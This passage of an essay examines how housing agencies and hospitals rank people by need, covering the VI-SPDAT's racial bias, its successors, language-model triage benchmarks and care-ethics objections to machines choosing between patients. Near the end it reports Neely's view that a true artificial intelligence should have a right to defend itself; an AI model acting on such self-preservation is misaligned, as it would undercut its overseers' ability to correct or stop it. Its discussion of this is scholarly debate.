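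Later research in Utah examined the VI-SPDAT alongside the longer SPDAT, which requires more assessor training. *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025), a summary by the National Low Income Housing Coalition, reports that the data covered 28,825 people. The short versions had poor internal consistency, while the long versions did better. Scores were more consistent when the same worker did both assessments, perhaps because people speak more openly to someone they know. An assessor may also remember last year's answers, which would make her scores more consistent but no more accurate.

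Assessments became less consistent as the time between them grew, especially when they were six months to a year apart. Many agencies reassess people only once a year. In that time a person may lose a job, find a partner or stop taking her medication, while the agency still ranks her by her old assessment.

### Who scored lower

Wilkey and colleagues analysed assessments from communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington State. About 35 per cent of white single adults scored high enough for permanent supportive housing, compared with 31 per cent of Black, Indigenous and other people of colour. The odds ratio was 0.76, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.85. The researchers describe people of colour as 32 per cent less likely to get a high score, but that figure comes from inverting the odds ratio. Their odds were 24 per cent lower, and the percentages above make them about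 11 per cent less likely to get a high score. A gap of that size still affects many people when an agency assesses thousands.

For families, the pooled data showed no significant racial difference in who reached the top band. Wilkey and colleagues do not know why. They suggest that agencies look at the number of children in each family, which was mostly missing from the researchers' own data.

The questions themselves may explain part of the gap among single adults. White people were more likely to score on eight of the sixteen subscales, and people of colour on only three, including sleeping outdoors and being unable to meet basic needs. One of the eight covers prescribed medication that the person is not taking, so someone who has never seen a doctor cannot score on it, however ill she is.

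Homeless Hub's *Racial and Gender Bias in the VI-SPDAT* (2021) reports similar results from a study of more than 1,300 adults in a southeastern city. White women had the highest scores, followed by white men, Black women and Black men. Black and white women were about equally likely to say that trauma had made them homeless, but white women reported more emergency room visits and more risky behaviour, both of which raise the score. The author suspects that Black women used formal healthcare less and were more reluctant to admit to anything illegal, given their communities' history with hospitals and the police.

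A difference in average scores does not prove that a tool is biased, because one group might have fewer of the problems it measures. *Chronically Inaccurate?* (Rehn, 2026) compares how groups with similar overall vulnerability score on particular items. Across 57,767 Utah records, people of colour, men, older adults and veterans scored lower than their counterparts. People of colour also had one of the highest rates of return to shelter when they received no housing, which would be unexpected if their lower scores reflected lower need.

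Rehn also reports that people without a housing voucher were back in a shelter after a median of 28 days, compared with 841 days for rapid re-housing and 1,522 for permanent supportive housing. The housing did not necessarily cause the whole difference, because vouchers were not assigned at random and some people who stayed away from shelters may have been sleeping in cars. Still, a gap that large is hard to attribute to selection alone.

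### The developer's defence

In December 2020, OrgCode announced that it would phase out the VI-SPDAT. It acknowledged that it had never designed the tool with racial or gender equity in mind. It had considered adding race and gender as criteria, but each time its advisers warned that this would violate fair-housing law. OrgCode could still change the questions, but few communities adopted the revised version it released in 2020.

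OrgCode's main defence is that communities misused the tool. The tool's name includes "Decision Assistance Tool", and the firm meant the score to be one piece of information, followed by a fuller assessment. Many communities used the score alone to match people with homes. The defence is partly fair, since even a score of 8 led only to a recommendation for further assessment. But an agency with hundreds of people waiting and few trained staff will be tempted to use whatever number it already has, and anyone who gives it a free questionnaire with three scoring bands should expect it to treat the bands as decisions. OrgCode itself says making the tool free to download, with no training required, was potentially a mistake.

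### When people have to prove they are vulnerable

The score depends mostly on what people say about themselves, so a person's place in the queue depends on how much she is willing to tell. Wilkey and colleagues quote an assessor from a Minnesota study who said that some of the questions "even seem incriminating". The assessors also said that they used to advise people to hide their problems, because housing programmes turned away people who had them, but that the same people now lose points if they hide them.

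Suppose a woman called Denise sleeps in her car. A stranger at a shelter desk asks whether she drinks, whether her former partner hurt her and whether she has trouble with the police. She says no each time and scores 6. A month later her circumstances are the same, but the person asking is an outreach worker who has visited her every week. This time she answers truthfully and scores 9, which qualifies her for an assessment for permanent supportive housing.

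The incentives may continue after the interview. If Denise starts taking her prescribed tablets and settles a court case, a reassessment would lower her score to 7, and she could lose her place just as her life begins to improve. That gives someone who understands the system a reason to put off reassessment, and a caseworker who wants to help her a reason not to suggest it, although few people would stop their medication to keep a point.

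A scored interview also leaves little room for what Tronto calls responsiveness. It uses Denise's words as evidence of damage, and much of what she might say about herself doesn't affect her score. For example, she could mention that her sister lives near one bus route or that she panics in lifts, and both facts matter to where she should live.

### What caseworkers know

In Los Angeles, staff who match people to homes discuss individual cases with caseworkers. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* explains that they may conclude that a score does not represent a person's true vulnerability. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that Los Angeles once used the score to set people's order in the queue, but that newer policy uses it only to help determine who is eligible.

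Some services avoid the single interview. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) describes a city whose frontline staff treat assessment as a gradual process of building trust through their ordinary work with each client. The city developed this approach with Indigenous organisations, frontline staff and people who had been homeless. It chose not to use the VI-SPDAT because these groups found that such tools can be biased. A worker who meets a client every week can notice that he has stopped shaving or no longer mentions his brother, and can go back to a question he avoided.

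A care theorist will find this attractive, but Moses and Oliva warn that full discretion leaves caseworkers' biases unchecked. Complete discretion also favours clients whose caseworkers argue well. If one worker persuades every meeting that her client is a special case and another is too tired to try, the second worker's clients wait longer for reasons unrelated to their needs. An agency that makes staff record why they depart from the score can check whether the departures favour particular workers or groups of clients.

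### What replaced it by 2026

No single successor has taken over. HUD still requires a standard process but lets each community choose its tool, and the replacements differ in what they count as need.

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced the interview with a prediction. Its own analysis in 2018 had found that the VI-SPDAT was not effective at identifying the people at greatest risk, according to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024). The Allegheny Housing Assessment uses a statistical model to estimate how likely four events are over the next twelve months if the person remains without housing, and turns the estimates into a score with a maximum of 10. The county says in Allegheny County's *Allegheny Housing Assessment* that this is far more accurate and equitable than the old tool, and that it spares people the trauma of answering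 sensitive questions during a crisis. Allegheny County publishes these figures for the current version:

| Event within 12 months | Share of everyone assessed | Share of people who score 10 | Share of those with the event who had scored 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient mental health stay | 12% | 29% | 26% |
| Four or more emergency room visits | 24% | 46% | 21% |
| Jail booking | 16% | 39% | 22% |
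| Any homelessness | 32% | 58% | 16% |

The model's scores clearly help predict inpatient stays, since people with the top score of 10 are more than twice as likely as average to have one. But of every 1,000 people assessed, about 120 will have an inpatient stay, and only about 31 of those 120 will have scored 10, while the other 89 will have been lower on the list.

The choice of events matters as much as the accuracy. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2026) counts an inpatient stay if Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for it. A woman who avoids hospitals out of fear may be in great danger without producing any of these records. Jail bookings depend partly on where the police patrol. *Discretionary Trees* (2023) met a similar limitation when it rebuilt the VI-SPDAT from administrative records. It had to award the point for crisis services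 based on the services people had received, so someone whom no service had ever reached would not get it.

A person's risk also differs from how much a home would help them. Suppose one man has a 40 per cent chance of a hospital stay whether or not he has a home, while another's chance would fall from 30 per cent to 5 per cent if he were housed. A model that predicts what happens to people who remain unhoused would rank the first man higher. Goodin's principle would favour the second, because his risk depends more on what the agency does. The first man may still have a strong claim to housing for other reasons, such as needing somewhere private to be ill.

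King County, which includes Seattle, stopped using the VI-SPDAT to prioritise people in October 2020. Since 2023 it has ranked them by how long they say their current period of homelessness has lasted, whether they are fleeing violence and whether they are sleeping without shelter. Regan (2026), in *Coordinated Entry Assessment Pilot Project*, lists the drawbacks of relying on length of homelessness, which leaves out age, medical conditions and pregnancy.

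According to Regan's figures, 984 of the county's 2,187 referrals to housing in 2025 failed, including 272 that the client refused and 163 in which nobody could reach the client. Some of those who refused may have had good reasons, such as a building far from a child's school. Even a fair ranking can produce offers that people don't want. The county's planned replacement for its current ranking system would begin with a short assessment of what kind of help a person needs. Only those who seem to need permanent supportive housing would have to answer detailed questions about their health, which would limit how many people have to disclose painful facts.

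In Multnomah County, which includes Portland, Oregon, a shorter questionnaire now determines who enters a "priority housing pool". Multnomah County Homeless Services Department's *The Multnomah Services and Screening Tool (MSST)* explains that officials adjust the size of the pool, and with it the scoring threshold, to the number of homes they expect over the next six months. A woman may therefore fall below the threshold in May and above it in November, though her circumstances haven't changed. This approach is more honest than leaving her on a list for years, and the county gives people in the pool a realistic date and asks about their housing preferences. About a quarter of those assessed are matched with housing. Fineman would ask about the other three quarters, who would still lack housing even with a better questionnaire.

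Los Angeles has a 19-item replacement, the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool, and *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026) advertises courses for staff who will use it. The tool followed a research project, described by USC Center for AI in Society (2023), that aimed to reduce the old tools' bias against groups including racial minorities, women and older people. New tools need the same scrutiny as the ones they replace. In *An Examination of the Measurement Invariance and Construct Validity*, Fackler, Cronley and King (2026) tested another successor, the Housing Prioritization Tool, on 1,180 people. The tool measured vulnerability comparably across racial groups but not fully across men and women, so the same score may mean different things for a man and a woman.

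The priorities are also changing. A notice from HUD used to direct communities to reserve HUD-funded permanent supportive housing for disabled people who had been homeless for a long time or repeatedly. The Regional Task Force on Homelessness' *New HUD Guidance* (2026) reports that HUD withdrew the notice in June 2026 and gave communities more freedom to set their own order. HUD also confirmed that an agency may offer a flat to the next household rather than keep it empty indefinitely for someone who isn't ready to accept it. That is sensible when homes are scarce, but the people who take longest to trust an outreach worker may be among the most vulnerable, and they will still need regular visits after the flat has gone to someone else.

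### Language models as triage officers

Housing agencies have weeks to correct a mistake, but emergency staff may have only seconds. When they cannot help everyone at once, they use triage, which means sorting people by how urgently they need help and how much it would benefit them. In one common disaster scheme, rescuers first send everyone who can walk to a separate area. They then check each remaining person's breathing, circulation and ability to follow a simple command. Anyone who fails a check is treated first, except that a person who still does not breathe after a rescuer opens his airway receives no further treatment for the time being.

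Such schemes have definite answers, so researchers can use them to test language models, the software behind chat assistants. *TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024) tested models on mass-casualty dilemmas with solutions designed by medical professionals. Most models consistently did better than random guessing, and models that were more capable overall did better still. Open-source models made more morally serious errors than other models.

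Doing better than chance is a low standard, because guessing among four categories gets a quarter of cases right, and nobody would let a nurse who got 40 per cent right run a disaster scene. Newer models have long since overtaken those tested in 2024, so the study's scores now matter less than its findings about wording. Models did best when the researchers described the scenario in neutral or factual terms, whereas in other tests of machine ethics, reminders to act ethically had helped. Prompts designed to mislead the models lowered their scores, though not to the level of chance. If wording can change the answer, software may rank two patients with the same injuries differently because their paramedics write differently.

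A single accuracy figure can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 20 of 100 casualties need immediate treatment. One model wrongly classifies 10 of those 20 as able to wait, and another wrongly gives priority to 10 people with light injuries. Both models are 90% accurate. Ten people may die because of the first model's errors. The harm from the second model's errors depends on how many ambulance crews are available, and with plenty of crews, nobody might be harmed. A hospital choosing between the models should therefore check which patients each one misclassifies.

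### Need, survival, desert and affiliation

Many triage decisions have no agreed answer. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, set up a programme called In the Moment to study how machines might make such decisions as trusted people would. A medical dataset from the programme appears in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024). The researchers used four small models from 2023, with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2. They gave each model a scenario with numbered options and asked it to choose and give its reasoning. They first recorded the models' choices without guidance, then tried to align those choices with a particular attribute of a human decision-maker, such as how much weight he gives to what people deserve.

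In this kind of work, the factors include how badly a person needs help, how likely he is to survive, whether he deserves priority and which side or group he belongs to. The first two are familiar from ordinary medicine, but the others are more troubling. Suppose two soldiers have equally severe wounds and one of them caused the explosion by ignoring an order. A model that ranks patients by what they deserve would put the other man first, but a doctor who did so would be punishing a patient, which isn't her job.

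Affiliation only superficially resembles the partiality that care ethicists defend. A medic who passes over a wounded civilian to treat a stranger in the same uniform is not protecting a relationship. Researchers may still have good reason to include both factors, because people do use them and designers who want to exclude them must be able to detect them. But it is dangerous to treat them as settings that any commander may adjust. Measuring how well a model follows a setting doesn't establish whether anyone should be allowed to choose it.

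### Choosing between two people and ranking three

Language models may also be used to rank people waiting for housing. *Street-Level AI* and *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) both concern language models' judgements and reproduce the VI-SPDAT questionnaire. A model that reads a caseworker's notes could take account of the sister near the bus route, which a points system ignores. But ranking everyone in a queue requires more than choosing sensibly between two people.

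Suppose a model compares three applicants for one home in pairs. It puts Ali ahead of Bea, Bea ahead of Carl, and Carl ahead of Ali. Each choice may have a plausible reason, but together they don't produce a ranking. Two of the eight possible patterns of results from three comparisons are cycles like this, so a model that chose at random would produce one a quarter of the time. The software still has to put someone first. If it compares Ali with Bea and then the winner with Carl, Carl gets the home. If it starts with Bea and Carl, Ali gets it, and if it starts with Carl and Ali, Bea does. The order in which the program reads the files would then decide who gets the home.

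An agency can test for this by having the model compare every pair of cases in a sample, first in one order and then in the other, and then repeating the whole test. Human caseworkers might also rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, so it would be worth giving them the same cases before concluding that the machine is worse.

The usual test for bias is to change one detail, such as a patient's race, sex or age, and see whether the ranking changes. Language models must be tested this way because they read the whole description and may respond to details that shouldn't matter. Results for age need more careful interpretation, since age can affect a patient's medical risk.

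The VI-SPDAT would have passed such a test despite its racial gap. Race earned no points on the questionnaire, so changing a person's race while leaving the answers alone would not have altered any score. The gap arose earlier, from which questions the designers chose, who had a doctor and who felt safe admitting to a crime. A triage model could have the same fault if nurses write down less about patients who speak little English. To detect it, an emergency department would need to use patients' later outcomes to check whether some groups were sicker than their place in the queue had implied.

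### What a written case leaves out

A test case already contains the relevant facts. If it mentions that a woman has jaw pain, somebody must have asked her about it or seen her holding her jaw. In a crowded waiting room, finding this out may be the hardest part of the work. The woman complained of tiredness, and a nurse noticed that she had gone grey. Tronto calls this attentiveness, and a test that begins with a finished description cannot measure it. If the nurse was busy and wrote only "tired", a model might read the notes correctly and still rank the woman last.

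Most such tests also stop after one answer, whereas triage on a ward or at an accident continues. Staff give a patient oxygen, see whether his breathing improves and move him up or down the order. The Utah studies found that housing scores became less reliable over months, and in an emergency department a score can be out of date in minutes. A better test would release information gradually and require the model to decide whom to check again. The model would lose marks if it never rechecked a patient who had stopped complaining.

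People who are waiting need care that a ranking does not provide. A patient facing a four-hour wait needs to know roughly how long it will be and which changes in his symptoms to report. If he leaves because nobody has spoken to him, being placed correctly in the queue has not helped him.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act treats emergency triage as a high-risk use of AI. This includes software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical help, sets priorities for dispatching them, or triages emergency patients. The Act also treats software as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. Its preamble mentions housing assistance as one of these.

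The makers of such systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable and representative data, keep technical documentation and logs, and show that the system is accurate and robust. They must also design it so that people can oversee it, including by disregarding or overriding its output. Hospitals and public bodies that use the systems have their own duties, such as assigning oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These requirements address several of the faults found in the VI-SPDAT, including untested reliability and untrained users, but they do not specify which patient should come first.

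The Act applies only to AI, so it would probably cover a predictive model like Allegheny's if a European city used one to decide who is eligible for housing, but probably not a questionnaire that a worker adds up by hand. A homeless person might suffer the same harm from either, and a city that wanted to avoid the paperwork could go back to a simple points system with all its defects.

The duties for these listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, a package of amendments postponed the Act's high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Laws on medical devices and data protection still apply until then, but a hospital that buys triage software this winter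 will have to ask for the test results itself.

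## Can a machine that does not care judge between people's needs?

Even if tests showed that software sorted a hospital's patients as well as its best nurses, critics could still object that software should not sort patients at all because it does not care about them. Critics mean different things by this. Some mean that a machine cannot properly attend to a patient, others that it risks nothing in dealing with her, and others that it has no reasons for its choice even when the choice is right. Better engineering might answer one of these objections but not another. Some may also be objections about care that have little to do with ranking.

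### Sensing a need and attending to it

In *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, Kimani (2026) describes how Tronto's four elements of care change when a machine takes over the work. Attentiveness becomes sensing, responsibility becomes oversight, competence becomes optimization and responsiveness becomes adaptive feedback. Attentiveness matters most for ranking, because nobody can rank an unnoticed need. On Kimani's account, an attentive carer notices a patient's need and also takes it as a claim on her, whereas a robot detects cues, ranks them and produces a response.

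In one of Kimani's examples, a robot detects the distress of a person with dementia and calms her with soothing sounds. Staff see that she is calm and conclude that the care is working, though no person has attended to her. The case gets worse if the ward also ranks patients by how distressed they seem. If she was agitated because she was in pain and couldn't say so, the robot has left her in pain and removed the sign that would have moved her up the list.

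Pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a finger, can distort a ranking too. Kimani reports that they overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, after being validated mainly on lighter skin. Suppose a Black patient's oxygen is at 88 per cent but the clip reads 94, while a white patient's clip correctly reads 91. A robot that goes first to the patient with the lower reading would wrongly choose the white patient, whose oxygen is actually higher.

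A nurse using the same two clips would get the same two numbers. If she is attentive, she may see that the first man is struggling to breathe and distrust his reading. If she is at the end of a double shift, she may not look up from the screen, and if she is prejudiced, she may think he is exaggerating. Kimani grants that machines do not tire or have moods. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint paper by machine ethicists and commentators, Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson add that people evolved to favour themselves and their own group, and that feelings often lead them to behave badly. A robot that also counted breaths could catch the false reading without feeling anything. The patient needs somebody or something to check the number, and a caring nurse is one way to get it checked.

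But machines and people tend to miss different patients. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 emergencies a year, 200 of them among patients with dark skin. Nurses overlook 50, spread evenly across all patients, so everyone runs a 5 per cent risk. A robot overlooks only 30, but all 30 have dark skin, so their risk rises to 15 per cent while everyone else's falls to zero. A hospital that counted only the total would see an improvement. Nurses can share a prejudice too, but to different degrees, whereas a robot has the same blind spot at every bed on every shift.

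Kimani also writes that even an advanced system "cannot identify what it has never encountered before". That is too strong for current software, which can often make sense of an unfamiliar combination of symptoms if someone describes it. But the software depends on that description, and designers and managers decide in advance which needs can count when they choose what the sensors measure and what staff write down. Better sensors would reduce this problem. They would not make the robot take the patient's need as a claim on itself, but it isn't clear that an unconscious man loses his place in the queue because the robot doesn't do so.

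### Nothing to lose

Kimani's deeper complaint is that a machine "cannot be affected in return". A nurse may be moved or troubled by what she sees at the bedside, and Kimani thinks this turns feedback into a moral response. Andtfolk and Estman (2026), in *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare*, reach a similar conclusion from the work of the nursing theorist Katie Eriksson. Her theory of "caritative" caring takes its name from *caritas*, which here means love, compassion and a willingness to respond to suffering. On this theory, caring is an ethical way of being with a suffering person, and someone could complete every task on the chart without caring in this sense.

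Andtfolk and Estman discuss Eriksson's ethical categories, including dignity, responsibility and ethical freedom. A robot may support a patient's dignity by helping to keep her safe, but its responsiveness does not come from mutual vulnerability. It carries out functions and bears no responsibility for them. They think only humans have ethical freedom, the capacity to judge what would be good for this patient and act on it. They would limit robots to monitoring, information and routine tasks, hoping this gives nurses more time for patients.

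Hämäläinen (2020), in *Responses to vulnerability*, explains why being vulnerable oneself should matter so much. She draws on Hegel and the philosopher Axel Honneth, for whom a person can experience herself as needy only in relation to another being with similar needs, when the two recognise each other. Care is therefore always from someone to someone. Otherwise, Hämäläinen argues, we would have to accept that an online algorithm could be a caregiver. Noddings similarly requires something of the patient, since she holds that caring is complete only when the other person receives it.

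Even if all this is true of care between two people, it doesn't follow that it is true of a choice between two patients. Hämäläinen argues that nobody can care attentively for several people at once, because their attention will fragment. Hämäläinen quotes the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that I must moderate the privilege I give to the person in front of me because I also stand in relation to other people, and that justice comes from this need for moderation. A nurse choosing between two patients has to step back from both, much as Collins thought she must put sympathy aside for a while. So the care that the machine lacks is something the nurse can't fully use when she makes that choice.

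Levinas adds that justice must be "held in check by the initial interpersonal relation". In a hospital, this seems to require that someone who has met the patients be able to correct their ranking. A machine cannot fill that role, but a hospital that uses one can still assign a person to it.

Exposure to pain and injury may make people better judges of need, since someone who has been in pain knows what she is weighing. This seems partly right, although doctors rank kidney stones above sprained ankles without having had either. Exposure can also make people worse judges. A nurse whom a patient punched last week may be afraid of him and find reasons to visit him last, while a robot has no such fear.

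### Coeckelbergh's criteria

Before these papers, Coeckelbergh's *Artificial agents, good care, and modernity* (2015) set out ten working criteria for good care that many objections to care robots take for granted. Good care tries to restore, maintain and improve health, and stays within bioethical principles and professional codes. It involves significant human contact, has emotional and relational sides as well as physical ones, and includes relatives and friends. Caregivers can find the work meaningful, and they use skill learned by doing as well as medical knowledge. The organisation limits the division of labour and does not let money become the main consideration. The patient accepts some vulnerability and dependence on others.

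A call list on a nurse's screen need not violate many of these criteria, since most concern what happens at the bedside once someone has arrived. Skill is the hardest criterion for it to meet. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse before any measurement changes, and she may be unable to explain how she knows.

Coeckelbergh draws a general rule from the criteria that the more a machine seems to the people involved to be doing the carer's job itself, the less place it has in care. If a robot seems to have replaced the nurse, people will expect it to feel a concern that it cannot give. Anyone who thinks a machine can really be concerned about a patient has the burden of proof. A machine that nurses and patients see as a tool is acceptable, because the nurse still gives the care.

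This rule works well for companion robots but badly for ranking needs. Suppose a program puts Mr Jones last in the queue. If it controls a humanoid robot with a face that walks past his door, it appears to be an agent. If it only reorders the list on a nurse's screen, it appears to be a tool, and if Mr Jones has never heard of it, it doesn't appear to him at all. He waits equally long in each case. Coeckelbergh also counts the nurse's perception, but a nurse with thirty beds may follow the list whether she sees the program as an agent or a tool.

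Coeckelbergh responds by shifting attention from machines to how care is organised. Hospitals already divide care into small, timed units, and Coeckelbergh borrows Marx's idea that such work reduces the worker to a machine. In that sense, care could be mechanical before robots were involved. A nurse who spends four minutes at each bed because her schedule allows four can hardly meet the criteria of good care either. Coeckelbergh would therefore rather repair the organisation of care and find a better role for machines than try to make artificial agents more ethical. This is good advice for a health minister, but someone or something must still decide the order in which to see the patients who have rung tonight.

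### The right bed for no reason

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, write about autonomous weapons, but their argument would also apply to a hospital ward. They hold that no list of rules can capture human moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules cannot replicate it. They add that even if a machine's choices matched the best human ones, it would not make them for the right reasons. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, say that the morally important decisions people will hand to robots include how to distribute benefits and burdens. Deciding which patient is seen first is plainly such a decision.

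Two nurses each go to an unconscious patient before a man who is shouting, one because the patient might die and the other because she dislikes the shouting man's accent. Both choose correctly, but only the first has judged between the patients' needs. The second nurse is also a practical worry, because she will choose wrongly when the man with the accent is the one who might die. A robot can avoid this mistake, and the hospital can check by swapping the accents in a thousand test cases and making sure the order of patients never changes.

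The philosophical objection remains, because even a robot that always picks the right bed doesn't pick it out of concern for anyone. But it has no bad reasons either, which makes it more like a ticket dispenser at a clinic than like the second nurse. The people who installed the dispenser have reasons for serving number 41 before number 42, but the device itself has none, and patients rarely feel wronged by that. It would be different if the clinic had installed it to discourage people who can't stand for long.

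Winfield (2016), in *Could we make a moral machine?*, takes a similar view and concludes that "robots don't need to be sentient to be ethical". Writing with Poulsen, Winfield gives the example of someone who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole. The intention behind the act makes it moral and not merely safe. Robots have no intentions of their own, but they carry out those of their designers.

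How far this reply succeeds depends on how the robot works. If staff write "greatest danger first" into its program, their reason for the rule also explains where the robot goes. But nobody may know whether software that learned its ordering from thousands of past cases ranks people by danger or by something that usually accompanied danger. Ben Byford, one of Winfield's co-authors, makes nearly the same point when he warns that machine learning may make it impossible to question the system's intention.

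Software that learns also weakens the claim about rules. Its programmers wrote down how it should learn, not what is right, so it doesn't have to judge badly just because moral judgement is hard to write down. Purves and colleagues could reply that software that matches good judgement still doesn't have it. That may be true, but their argument would then depend entirely on the claim about reasons.

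The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects on other grounds. He argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, and that the force of what she says about it depends partly on the life she has led. A nurse who had to leave one of two dying men may tell his widow how she decided, and the widow may accept it because of who is speaking, which no robot could replace. But most rankings aren't dilemmas of this kind, and a hospital wants a choking patient to be treated first whichever nurse is on duty.

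### Result or practice

In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) propose deciding whether a part of a nurse's work needs a person by asking what the point of the activity is. People do goal-directed activities for a further result, as with surgery to restore health or an ordinary drive to get somewhere. They do practice-oriented activities, such as sport or spending an evening with friends, largely for their own sake. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe think people may delegate goal-directed work to a robot but should arguably keep practice-oriented work for themselves.

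Most care is both a way to reach a goal and a practice valued in itself, so Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe describe it in finer detail and look for parts that can be separated. When a nurse lifts a patient, she also earns the patient's trust, and nobody can separate the two. Some patients want the contact and others would rather have a machine. Since both views are legitimate, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would mostly leave the choice to the patient. But collecting urine from children on chemotherapy can be separated from the nurse's attention to the child, and it exposes nurses to toxins. They imagine a "wee-bot" that fetches the sample but requires a nurse to confirm her presence before and after, so that she stays involved and responsible.

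Choosing which patient to see first seems only partly goal-directed. Nobody values triage for its own sake, and a patient who can't breathe wants the right order quickly, however anyone arrives at it. But the nurse does three things: she finds out who needs what, compares the needs, and tells somebody that he will have to wait. The comparison can be separated from the rest about as cleanly as the urine sample can, but finding out can't, because a nurse who walks round to see who is worst also reassures people and notices things she wasn't looking for. If a robot did her rounds as well as the comparison, patients would lose what they lose when a robot lifts them.

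The way the choice is made also matters more when the needs are closer in urgency. When one patient may die and another wants a pillow, only the result matters. When two patients are in equal pain, neither order gives a better result, so what matters is whether anyone listened to both and explained the choice to the one who waits. A robot could toss a coin fairly, which would satisfy some patients, but others would want a person to have heard them first.

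The approach can't settle this case, because the two groups can't both have their way. Each patient can decide how she would like to be lifted, but one order has to cover the whole ward. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe accept that an institution cannot always follow individual preferences. They also warn that once robots are widespread, economic pressure may lead institutions to use them regardless of what patients want, and a hospital short of nurses has an incentive to describe its work as goal-directed. The wee-bot's safeguard is also hard to apply here. If the robot had to wait for a nurse who is twenty minutes away, both patients would go without help. It would have to set off at once and let the nurse change the order when she answers.

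### The dispute over artificial moral agents

Van Wynsberghe would let a robot fetch samples but opposes selling robots that reason about right and wrong. An artificial moral agent is a machine that reasons morally about a situation without direct input from a person. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine the reasons machine ethicists give for building one: that such machines are inevitable, and that they would prevent harm, earn public trust, prevent immoral use, reason better than people and teach us about morality. They find none of these reasons adequate and conclude that commercial development of these machines should stop until somebody offers better ones.

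Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's most useful distinction is between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. A therapy dog works among frail people, but nobody expects it to reason ethically. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, works where lives are at stake, but it only informs the operator, who decides. Engineers prevent harm by fitting lawnmowers with guards and lifts with door sensors, and have never needed to give these machines morals. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that if machine ethicists want safe robots, they should call them safe rather than moral. If a machine is too complex for anyone to predict, people can restrict where it operates, as they do with AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go.

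Poulsen and colleagues reply separately and disagree with one another. Winfield concedes that such agents are not inevitable, but thought in 2019 that a halt to commercial development was premature because development had not begun. Companies now sell general assistants with written rules for weighing harms, so the proposed halt would now mean withdrawing products. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* goes further and argues that machines that are both general and good will have to make their own moral judgements.

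Fabio Fossa has the best answer on safety. He imagines a robot that feeds a weak but clear-headed patient without hurting her, and keeps feeding her after she has decided to stop eating. The robot is safe, but something is still morally wrong. A robot that never bumps into anyone but always serves the loudest patient first is safe in the same sense. Fossa also argues that when a task calls for moral agency in a person, giving the whole task to an autonomous machine also gives it a moral role. Engineers could make the machine stop whenever a moral question arises, but it would then be of little use. On a ward at night, stopping would also leave both patients waiting.

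Alejandro Rosas suggests a way between the two sides. He writes that a patient's needs are "just facts", which a care robot can detect and act on by fixed if-then rules. The programmers use moral principles to write the rules, but the robot only has to follow them. It needs no more moral reasoning than a cash machine, which deals honestly with customers because its designers built it that way. Such a robot could rank the shouting man below the unconscious one without being a moral agent. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would have little reason to object to its reasoning, though they might still object to leaving it alone with the choice.

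A man's bleeding is a fact, but putting it before another man's pain takes a judgement, which Rosas's programmers have to make for patients they have never seen. They can do so responsibly when the difference between the needs is large. When it is small, the Andersons seem right that a machine should not act on its own where ethicists have reached no consensus. A hospital following both Rosas and the Andersons would let the robot sort the clear cases by rule and have it call someone for the rest.

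Erica Neely thinks the critics apply a double standard, since nobody makes people wait for settled moral principles before they act. Her argument is fair against anyone who demands perfection of machines, but it is less persuasive about close cases on a ward, where the hospital can usually ask a nurse.

### What better machines would change

Better machines would weaken much of the argument from attention. A robot that could detect a change in someone's breathing, a grey face or a faulty oximeter reading would miss fewer patients than most night staff do. People would still have to decide what counts as a need, and the robot would still not be company for anyone. Better machines alone would not answer the arguments from vulnerability and right reasons, because neither depends on machines making mistakes. A machine that made none could still have nothing at stake and no concern for the person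 it chose.

To answer those, engineers would have to build what the philosopher James Moor called a full ethical agent, with consciousness, intentions and free will. Winfield considers this so distant that it is only of theoretical interest. Rosas hopes such a machine could be free of human selfishness, because nobody would have to program it to put itself first, but Neely thinks it would be wrong to deny a true artificial intelligence the right to defend itself.

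Neely's point is a problem for anyone who wants to build robots that can be hurt so that they will care properly. A robot with something to lose has a reason to avoid losing it, so it might hesitate outside the violent patient's door just as the nurse does. It would also have a claim of its own, as Kittay's overworked nurse has, so a hospital that wanted its help in choosing between two patients would have to consider the robot's needs as well.

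## Who answers for the choice, and what does delegation do to carers?

Even a robot that never chose the wrong patient would make somebody wait, and sometimes that patient would come to harm. Suppose Mr Hall and Mrs Reyes both begin to struggle for breath one night, on a ward with one nurse, and their chances are equal. The nurse goes to Mrs Reyes, and Mr Hall dies. His daughter asks why nobody came to him. If the nurse made the choice, the daughter can ask her to explain it. But the hospital may have delegated the choice, meaning that it left the judgement to a machine and no person made it in this particular case. The daughter may then find nobody who is answerable, meaning able and obliged to give reasons for the choice to the people it affected.

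### What the hospital owes Mr Hall's daughter

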